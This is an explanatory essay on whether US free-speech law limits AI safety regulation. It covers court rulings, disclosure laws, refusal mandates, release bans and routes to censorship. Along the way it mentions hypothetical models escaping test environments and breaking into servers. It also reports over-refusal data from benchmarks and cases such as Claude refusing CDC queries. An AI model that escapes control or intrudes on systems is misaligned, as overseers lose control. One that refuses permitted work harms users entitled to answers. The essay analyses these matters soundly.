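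Three lawyers discussed these claims at a briefing for Congress on 22 September 2026, hosted by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026). Corbin Barthold, of the technology trade association NetChoice, put listeners' rights first, pointing out that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though Aristotle has no First Amendment rights. He deliberately left the companies' rights until last, although he thinks that even setting how often a model disagrees with its user is an expressive decision.

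Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, agreed that the main rights belong to users. She stressed that the First Amendment has never been absolute, and that nobody has settled who is liable when a chatbot's information leads to harm. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center rejected both extreme answers. She said that some of what developers do is expressive but a lot of it isn't, and that the difficulty is telling them apart. Still, she thinks government control over the viewpoints people encounter is probably the largest First Amendment danger in this area.

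In *AI and the First Amendment*, an essay written before the briefing, Barthold (2026) responded to the argument that a chatbot is just a product by pointing out that a book is a product too. He warned that without constitutional protection, officials could order a model to avoid discussing Gaza or to treat diversity programmes as toxic. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), by the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson, similarly concludes that AI output is protected, based on the rights of developers, users and listeners.

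The law professor Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that nobody with constitutional rights communicates anything when a model produces a sentence, because the model's developer neither knows nor intends the sentence's content. He accepts that a rule on outputs could still interfere with people's ability to listen or speak, but thinks courts should then apply the more lenient tests they use for rules on conduct.

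Precedent gives Salib some support. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), the Supreme Court held that the government could refuse a man permission to visit Cuba, where he wanted to learn about conditions. The refusal reduced what he could learn, but the Court treated it as a limit on action. But a chatbot's answer seems closer to Lamont's mail than to a trip abroad, because the user receives words and the government would be objecting to what they mean. Salib's argument is more persuasive about AI agents, because an agent that breaks into a server may not be communicating anything to anyone.

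### What have courts decided so far?

The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal court in Florida. A mother sued the developer of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case because the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway made three decisions that matter here:

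- The company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, just as a beer seller had once been allowed to challenge a law on behalf of its customers.
- She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its chatbot to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how they were alike.
- The app was a product under Florida's liability law where the mother's claims concerned its design, such as missing age checks, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in the app.

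Judge Conway left the question open, and the case later settled, but people on both sides have read more into her order than it contains. The Tech Justice Law Project, which supports the mother's case, describes the order as rejecting the company's First Amendment argument. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) more cautiously says that the answer "might be no". The free speech group FIRE fairly criticized the judge's analysis as "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

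Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts the order with a Georgia state ruling that suggested a chatbot's output could be expressive. In the best-known Georgia case, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a judge rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false ChatGPT answer and applied the constitutional limits that protect human speakers from such claims.

Later orders in chatbot cases contain little about speech. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked and to hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. That month a federal judge also ruled that a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI did not have to wait for a similar state case, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't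 be halted* (2026).

Cases about other technology may matter more. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose refused to block a California law that restricts personalised social media feeds, because Google, Meta and TikTok had not shown that it infringed their First Amendment rights, according to Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which is hostile to the ruling, summarises it as protecting a company's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. The Supreme Court had left room for this in *Moody* by not deciding how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. If judges extended the idea to chatbots, a developer's decision to make its model refuse a request might have more protection than the model's answers.

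### Five safety rules, from safest to most exposed

None of these rulings decides whether a government may regulate a frontier model for safety, but existing doctrine allows a rough ranking of five common rules.

| Rule | Likely test | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the weights | Rational basis, or intermediate scrutiny at most | Low |
| Report an incident | *Zauderer* or intermediate scrutiny | Low, if the report sticks to facts |
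| Publish a safety framework | Intermediate scrutiny, or strict scrutiny for the parts that require opinions | Medium |
| Refuse instructions for making a pathogen | Strict scrutiny, if the output is speech | High, but a narrow rule could survive |
| Do not release this model | Depends on the reason; possibly a prior restraint | High if the reason is what the model says, lower if it is what the model does |

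### Securing the weights

A model's weights are a kind of computer code, and courts have sometimes treated code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order that stopped a website from posting it. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the order was aimed at what the program did, not at any idea it expressed.

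Preston Byrne (2026), a lawyer who represents clients against online censorship, takes the broader view in *Who Aligns the Aligners?* that software development is generally protected expression unless the developer intends to commit a crime or help with one. *Corley* is hard to reconcile with that view, since the website lost without any finding that it intended a crime.

A rule that makes a developer protect unreleased weights from theft is even safer from a free-speech challenge, because it doesn't stop the developer from saying anything. A ban on publishing weights would be harder to defend. The government could still point out that programmers can read source code and learn from it, whereas nobody can find an argument by reading several hundred billion numbers. But researchers do learn from studying weights, and they would probably make that point in court.

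### Incident reports and safety frameworks

Requiring a company to publish something also regulates its speech, since the right to speak includes a right to stay silent. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose the possible court costs.

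Judges have since become less willing to apply this lenient test. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a state law requiring social media companies to report how they dealt with categories such as hate speech and misinformation. As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, the judges suggested that the state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies, but not to take positions on politically charged topics. The same court also blocked a requirement that online services report whether they might expose children to harmful content. Those reports would have gone to the state, not the public, so keeping reports confidential doesn't by itself solve the First Amendment problem.

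The closest precedent for a compulsory risk report is a climate case, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. On 9 November 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but found that another law, which required reports on climate-related financial risk, was probably unconstitutional. The emissions figures were factual, and the judges compared them to product warnings for investors. The risk law "requires companies to answer a speculative and contested policy question" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected to making companies predict future laws and lawsuits and judge how climate change should influence their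 strategy. The ruling is preliminary, and the full court could rehear the case.

An AI incident report resembles the emissions figures. It records when a model escaped from a test environment and which servers it reached. Airlines and drug companies have long filed similar reports.

California's SB 53 is a more mixed case. A safety framework mostly describes what the company already does, much like an existing moderation policy, and the results of tests on the company's own model are also facts. But SB 53 also requires a summary of the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk, which is partly a prediction about a subject on which politicians increasingly disagree. A developer could argue that this requirement is like the one in the climate-risk law. The state could reply that the developer is assessing its own product, using thresholds it chose, and that customers want to know whether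 the product is dangerous. That is a good reply, but the state would have a stronger case if the law required only test results and safeguards and left officials to draw their own conclusions about the risk.

The ruling on an AI law that comes closest to this question is *X.AI v. Bonta*. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law (decision reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people choose between models. He rejected xAI's claim that California was trying to influence the opinions in its models' output, because nothing in the statute suggested that. But he applied intermediate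 scrutiny instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test for compelled disclosures, and said xAI had a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against governments, supports California, arguing that courts should review laws less strictly when they require companies to disclose accurate facts about their products. If the court agreed, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would be easier to defend. xAI also claims that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). SB 53 is less vulnerable to that claim because it lets companies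 redact trade secrets.

### Refusing to explain how to make a pathogen

A law that requires a model to refuse certain biology questions is content-based, because whether it applies depends entirely on what the answer would say. The government might avoid strict scrutiny by relying on the exception for speech integral to criminal conduct. A robber who says "hand over the money" has no free speech defence, because the words are part of the crime. The usual source for this exception is *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which the Supreme Court let Missouri stop union members from picketing a company to make it join an illegal boycott.

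The exception fits a terrorist who asks for the instructions much better than it fits the developer. Courts applying similar reasoning to published instructions have generally looked for intent. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. An appeals court let the suit proceed, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals. Federal law on teaching people to make weapons of mass destruction also requires either intent or knowledge that the student plans to use one, and a developer that sells a general chatbot has neither.

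A pending lawsuit may clarify whether AI output is protected speech. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and argues that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

If the exception doesn't apply and the output is speech, the rule has to survive strict scrutiny. Preventing a pandemic is about as compelling as a government interest can be, so the argument would be over whether the rule is narrow enough. Suppose a required filter stops 99% of dangerous requests but also refuses 0.5% of harmless biology questions. If a model receives 100 dangerous requests and a million harmless questions a day, the filter stops 99 dangerous requests and refuses 5,000 questions from students, doctors and researchers. A judge would ask whether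 the state could achieve nearly as much with fewer wrongful refusals, for example by letting verified researchers through. A rule limited to detailed steps that aren't already public would also be easier to defend than one covering "dangerous biology".

The government won a similar case in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), when the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even advice on peaceful methods. But that ban covered people who knowingly worked with such a group, whereas most people who ask a chatbot about viruses have no connection to terrorism.

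In July 2026 xAI sued to block a broader ban on one kind of output, Minnesota's law against "nudification" technology, which produces fake nude images of real people. Techdirt harshly criticizes such apps but still considers the law far too broad. A loss for Minnesota would be a warning to legislators against drafting a rule on dangerous biology as loosely.

### Do not release this model

Lawyers disagree most about orders that keep a model off the market. Some see a chatbot as a medium of expression. To them, such an order resembles closing a printing press because of what it might print, since the government would silence millions of harmless conversations to prevent a few dangerous ones. Others see a chatbot as a product and think the order is like keeping an unsafe drug or aircraft off the market.

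The reason for the order may matter more than either comparison. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York closed an adult bookshop because people were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court found no First Amendment problem because the state objected to the prostitution, not the books. An order against a model because it keeps breaking into other companies' servers would be similar, while an order against one because it explains virology too well is closer to banning a book for what it teaches.

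*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) also helps the government. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the video app or have it banned in the United States, where about 170 million people used it. The Supreme Court assumed that the law affected speech but applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it, because the government's concern about China collecting Americans' data was unrelated to the videos' content. An overseer would need a similarly content-neutral reason and evidence that this was its actual reason.

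If a court did treat the order as a prior restraint, its ruling could depend on the procedure for issuing the order. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that a censor must go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof, and may hold up the film only briefly while a judge decides. Anthropic's draft bill would fit those requirements fairly well, because the government would have to persuade a federal judge before suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act would fit them badly, because a model could be out of use for 45 days before any judge saw the evidence.

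## Could safety standards be used to censor AI outputs?

A free-speech claim only helps a developer that is willing to sue. A company that needs officials' goodwill for its next release may find it easier to adjust its model's outputs to suit them, and no court would review the change.

### The case against a safety overseer

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier developers with access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Byrne, the lawyer who defends clients against online censorship, replied that the comparison fails because "financial accounting fraud is not a constitutional right; speech is". He thinks social media has already shown how such arrangements turn out, and his example is the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, a voluntary advertising body founded in 2019,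 which wrote standards for keeping adverts away from harmful content. The House Judiciary Committee accused the alliance of working with regulators to push Twitter towards particular moderation decisions, including silencing Donald Trump, and of arranging boycotts if the company refused. Byrne expects AI evaluators to behave the same way, except that they would also see a company's internal systems.

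The committee's account comes from its Republican majority, and advertisers are free to choose where they spend their money. But if the government could block a model because of an evaluator's report, that report would have far more influence than an advertiser's complaint.

Londoño (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, sees the danger in the government's power to punish developers with few clear limits. An official who can stop a product worth millions of dollars a day for vague safety reasons could censor it without a censorship law or any mention of politics. This would affect many people because, according to Barthold, 60% of Americans use AI to find information, and nearly three-quarters of those under 30 do.

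Supporters of safety standards reply that the rules concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, not political speech. This is true of the enacted state laws. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by harm on the scale of 50 deaths in a single incident, so a chatbot's opinion of Trump's immigration policy doesn't qualify, even if the governor dislikes it. Salib argues that effective safety rules must limit what AI systems "say", but a limit on instructions for making a pathogen affects very little political speech. The reply is less convincing about how officials will behave, because they can use a power for reasons the statute doesn't mention.

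### Four routes from safety to censorship

| Route | What has to happen | What would block it |
|---|---|---|
| A vague definition of harm | The law covers something like "harm to society", and an official counts an opinion as harm | A closed list of physical hazards |
| Approval power as leverage | A developer needs consent to release a model, and an official asks for an unrelated change in return | Published criteria, a short deadline and a judge |
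| Informal pressure | An official with power over contracts or investigations complains about an answer, and the company gives way | A record of contacts and a right to sue over coercion |
| Over-cautious developers | The law punishes harmful answers but not needless refusals, so developers block lawful questions | Narrow duties, safe harbours and published refusal rates |

Safety standards can make developers over-cautious even if no official wants to censor anything. Suppose answering a borderline question earns a developer one cent but carries a one in ten million chance of a $1 million fine. The expected fine is ten cents, so refusing is more profitable, even though almost everyone who asks the question is harmless. Competition discourages over-caution, since people leave a chatbot that refuses too much.

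### China's political tests

China's government defines harm in political terms and also has the power to approve AI products. Since 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes how this registration process became a licensing regime that gives the government a veto over AI outputs.

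The details come from Technical Committee 260, the same body that publishes China's AI safety framework. Its 2024 requirements for generative AI became the basis of a national standard in November 2025. Under the 2024 text, a company has to prepare three sets of questions:

- at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, with acceptable answers to at least 90% of those sampled
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95%
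- at least 500 questions that the model should answer, with a refusal rate of no more than 5%

The list of risks starts with violations of "core socialist values", such as damaging the country's image, and also includes discrimination and breaches of intellectual property. Some of the questions a model should answer are about China's political system, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse all political questions.

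For *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four models from China and five from elsewhere. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. One of them described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

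Some of that gap may come from training on an internet that China had already censored. Pan and Xu also asked their questions in both Chinese and English. The answers differed less between languages than between models, which suggests that developers' decisions matter a great deal, though it doesn't rule out an effect from the training data.

Omissions are harder to notice than refusals, because a user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara gave DeepSeek's model 646 politically sensitive prompts and compared its written reasoning with its final answers. Material about government accountability and civic protest often appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer.

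These studies show how thoroughly a government can shape answers when it tests for political content before release. They are weaker evidence that a law about weapons would expand to cover political content, because China's rules covered it from the start.

### The order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers. In December the White House budget office told agencies how to write these principles into contracts. A company that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay to remove its model.

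The government has wide freedom to choose what it buys, and an agency that wants neutral summaries of public comments has a good reason to ask for them. But a neutral rule wouldn't single out one side's ideas as the example of bias. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) places the order within a broader federal effort, which also involves the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, to dictate the values of models that millions of people use.

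The order's effect on the public depends on whether developers make a separate version for the government. In a 2013 case about money for fighting HIV, the Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't make private groups adopt the government's view on prostitution as a condition of funding. By analogy, the order is easier to defend in court if it only affects the version that agencies use. A large developer can afford a separate version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, but a smaller one may give everyone the model that satisfies its biggest customer.

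It is hard to tell whether the order has changed any answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias within four months of it, but they also had commercial reasons to do so. The R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America’s real advantage over China* accepts that many models reflect elite biases but warns conservatives not to "build a right-coded censorship machine to fight a left-coded one".

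### When does pressure become coercion?

Lawyers call informal government pressure on a company to change what it publishes "jawboning". The leading case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which now houses the state's AI office. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that after a school shooting in 2018 she told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated breaches of insurance law if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that such a deal, if it happened, would violate the First Amendment.

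An official may criticise a speaker and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not threaten to use government power to suppress its views. Judges distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. A senator who says on television that a chatbot is biased is probably persuading. If an official in the AI office told a developer that its paperwork would go more smoothly once its model stopped criticising the governor, that would almost certainly be coercion.

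Winning such a case is difficult. An appeals court later ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies because the users who sued couldn't show that the pressure had caused the companies to remove their posts. AI users would find causation even harder to prove, because people know what their deleted posts said, but few know what a chatbot would have told them before an official complained.

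Andrew Bailey, the Missouri attorney general behind that lawsuit, wrote to AI developers in July 2025 to demand explanations after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. FIRE, the free speech group, points out the irony and argues that he was warning every developer that a single politically sensitive answer could bring an investigation. Bailey relied on consumer protection law, so he didn't need an AI safety statute to apply this pressure.

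In India, a model's answers did change after the government objected to one of them. In February 2024 a government minister said that Google's Gemini had broken Indian law with an answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. A week later the government told companies to get its permission before releasing unreliable models, a demand it soon dropped. Google then restricted Gemini's answers about elections, first in India and later elsewhere. The company said it was being cautious and did not attribute the decision to the government, so a court would struggle to call it coercion.

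### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In the best-documented American dispute, Anthropic kept its own safety limits against the government's wishes. Its contracts barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

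The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He then formally labelled the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic sued over each label and won one of the two cases.

| | Section 3252, a 2010 defence procurement law | 2018 procurement security law |
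|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or maliciously subvert a system | Manipulate a product so that it stops working, whatever the motive |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No, the reason was a refused contract term |
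| Did procedural errors matter? | Yes | No, any error was harmless |
| Result | Judge set the label aside | Label stands |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin asked whether Anthropic had engaged in protected speech, whether the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and whether the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that the government then had to prove it would have acted the same way without the speech, and that it failed to do so. The Pentagon's memorandum said the risk had increased as Anthropic became more "hostile" in the press. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin relied on *Vullo* to reject the argument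 that a dispute over business terms can't involve speech.

In Washington, two of the three judges agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company rejected an essential term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

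Some of the difference may come from the judges, and Lin was also reviewing Trump's and Hegseth's broader bans. But the wording of the statutes clearly mattered, because the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. On largely the same facts, a law requiring an adversary with malicious aims protected the company, while one covering anyone who might manipulate a product did not. Drafters of AI safety laws should therefore pay attention to how broadly they word their definitions.

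The dispute wasn't about Claude's political opinions, so it doesn't show that safety rules lead to censorship. But it shows how much a security designation can hurt a company before the courts reach a final decision. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The Brennan Center, which studies law and democracy, thinks the dispute served as a warning to the whole industry.

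### What an approval power has already changed

The June 2026 order on frontier models set up a voluntary review and ruled out licensing. Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that within weeks the government had used the review system to shape the release terms of two leading models. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models that June, the company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

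Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse in some ways than formal licensing. The government relied on verbal evidence, and the public learned of the alleged flaw from the press. When Claude Fable returned, it had new restrictions and passed more requests to weaker models, so someone with a lawful question about computer security may get a worse answer than before. This is a rare documented case of US government action changing what a model will do for the public.

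There is no evidence that officials asked for political changes as well. But the two sides negotiated in private, and nothing in the process would have stopped such a request or revealed it.

### Europe's rules on outputs

The EU's code of practice lists four systemic risks that developers must assess. Three resemble the American hazards. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers with persuasion, deception or personalised messages.

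The word "persuasion" in that definition is troubling because honest arguments also persuade. Suppose a chatbot gives thousands of voters well-sourced reasons to oppose a new migration law. An official who supports the law might call that large-scale distortion of beliefs, though the word "strategic" in the definition makes the charge harder to sustain. The code calls for developers to assess and reduce a risk but doesn't specify which opinions to block. Over-caution is therefore the more likely problem, since a developer could easily reduce the risk by making its model avoid the subject of elections. Limiting the definition to deception and hidden targeting would remove much of the danger.

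The AI Act's labelling duties are less of a concern because they add information without changing the message. They require disclosure of deepfakes and of some AI-written text on matters of public interest. Text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for is exempt, and obvious satire needs only a light disclosure.

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban restricts a type of output directly, but an inspector can usually apply it without considering what opinion an image expresses. It may still raise a few hard cases. In 2025 the American cartoon *South Park* showed a deepfake of a naked Trump as political satire, and a regulator might have to decide whether a tool for making such images was lawful.

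### Do models refuse too much, and is the law to blame?

Researchers measure over-refusal by asking models harmless questions that sound dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) has 250 of them, including how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38%. *OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2024) used many more prompts and found that models that refused more of the harmful requests generally refused more of the harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9.

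Newer models do much better on some tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, refused 0.02% of harmless requests. That figure isn't comparable with the 38% for Llama 2, because the company used its own questions, and ordinary requests are easier than ones designed to sound dangerous. A model with a low average refusal rate can also have a high rate in one field. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff had ordinary reasons to ask about disease. The agency was using the commercial version, and the court record shows that Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

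None of these measurements links over-refusal to a safety law. Llama 2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both came out before any American frontier safety law took effect, so their refusals reflected the developers' own policies, perhaps along with fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Lukianoff and Thierer argue that the growing number of American laws is pushing developers to build "more hedged, more lawyered, and more sanitized systems". That is plausible for laws that punish particular answers, but much less so for SB 53, which requires developers to publish their plans and doesn't penalise individual answers. The Chinese studies provide the best evidence of a link between law and refusals, but they concern a very different kind of law.

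New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027. Researchers could test the claim by asking models the same harmless questions before and after that date, including models from developers that the laws don't cover. Models change for many other reasons, so only a large and sudden increase in refusals among the covered companies would be convincing.

### Drafting a law that resists censorship

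The most important protection against censorship is a list of hazards that officials can't extend by regulation. Congress would have to amend the law to add a new danger, which is slow. An emergency clause could cover new physical dangers for a few months without letting anyone add "misinformation" to the list.

A statute should also forbid officials from basing any approval, order or penalty on the viewpoint a model's outputs express. Officials could still restrict subject matter, such as instructions for growing a pathogen, but could not treat a model more harshly because its outputs criticised vaccine policy. The ban needs an exception for government purchases, since an agency may want a model to explain the agency's policies, but the exception should cover only the version the agency buys.

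Orders need to be in writing, and officials should publish them along with every change they asked the developer to make. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, would go further and combine mandatory disclosures and judicial review with a possible override by Congress. An override would be a weak check, because since 1983 the Supreme Court has required Congress to pass a law to cancel an official's decision, and the president could veto that law.

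Court review has to be quick, and the government should have to start it and prove its case, as *Freedman v. Maryland* required of film censors in 1965. Three years later, the Supreme Court rejected a Chicago scheme whose administrative stage could take 50 to 57 days. In 1971 it upheld a customs law on obscene imports by reading deadlines into it of 14 days to start a case and 60 to finish. The FRONTIER Act's possible 45-day wait is uncomfortably close to Chicago's, and the developer would have to bring the case. Congress could instead make the government go to court within three days of an emergency order, and have the order lapse after 14 days unless a judge extends it. This would make the law safer to defend, whether or not courts treat a model's output as speech.

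Finally, officials should record every request to change a model's answers, including phone calls, and publish the record after perhaps 90 days. Users could then compare the date of a request with a change in the model, which would help them show that one led to the other, a link the plaintiffs in *Murthy* failed to establish. Some officials would leave calls out, so developers should be able to file their own accounts.

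### One answer under two clauses

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. The chatbot replies that a leak is plausible, describes the kind of virus research critics suspect, and argues that governments should restrict it. Scientists and politicians have disagreed about the virus's origin for years. In early 2021, Facebook removed claims that the virus was man-made, but it stopped that May.

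A vague clause might read:

> No developer shall deploy a model that generates content posing a serious risk to public health or social stability.

An official who thinks the theory undermines trust in science could call the answer a risk to public health. After an election, a new official who believes the theory could say the same of an answer that dismissed it. Both claims would be close to the ordinary meaning of the phrase. A cautious developer would probably make its model decline the question, leaving users on both sides without an answer.

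A narrower clause might read:

> No developer shall deploy a model that gives detailed instructions, unavailable from other sources, that would materially help a person without expert training make or release a biological agent capable of killing more than 50 people. No official may rely on the viewpoint an answer expresses.

Under this wording the answer is lawful, because describing a type of research and arguing for a ban doesn't tell anyone how to make a virus. If the user then asked for the laboratory steps and the model supplied them, the clause might apply, regardless of any opinions expressed about Covid-19. People could still argue about "materially help" and "detailed", but biologists can test those claims in a laboratory, whereas no experiment can settle what counts as "social stability".

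### Which proposals have these protections?

| Law or proposal | How closed is the list of hazards? | When would a judge become involved? |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Closed | When the state sues for a penalty |
| FRONTIER Act | Closed | After a final order, if the developer sues |
| Anthropic's draft | Closed | Before the government can suspend a model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Partly open | After the order, if the developer sues |
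| Senate negotiators' draft | Undecided, but covers models judged "unsafe" | If the developer challenges a block |

The AI Kill Switch Act has the loosest definition of an incident among the detailed proposals, because it includes a model pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. In July 2025, after a change to its instructions, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts, which the company said it hadn't intended. A homeland security secretary might call that an unintended goal and order a shutdown over offensive but lawful speech. Requiring physical harm or an actual attempt to escape control would prevent this.

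These bills protect political speech mainly through their definitions of catastrophic risk, which would do little to stop officials from pressuring a developer in a private phone call or threatening its contract. A ban on viewpoint conditions and a public record of contacts between officials and developers might attract support from both parties, since the White House's legislative framework has a section on "Preventing Censorship and Protecting Free Speech", according to the Cato Institute. Congress could pass both measures without first agreeing on safety standards, and they would also cover the procurement, export and consumer protection powers that officials already use.
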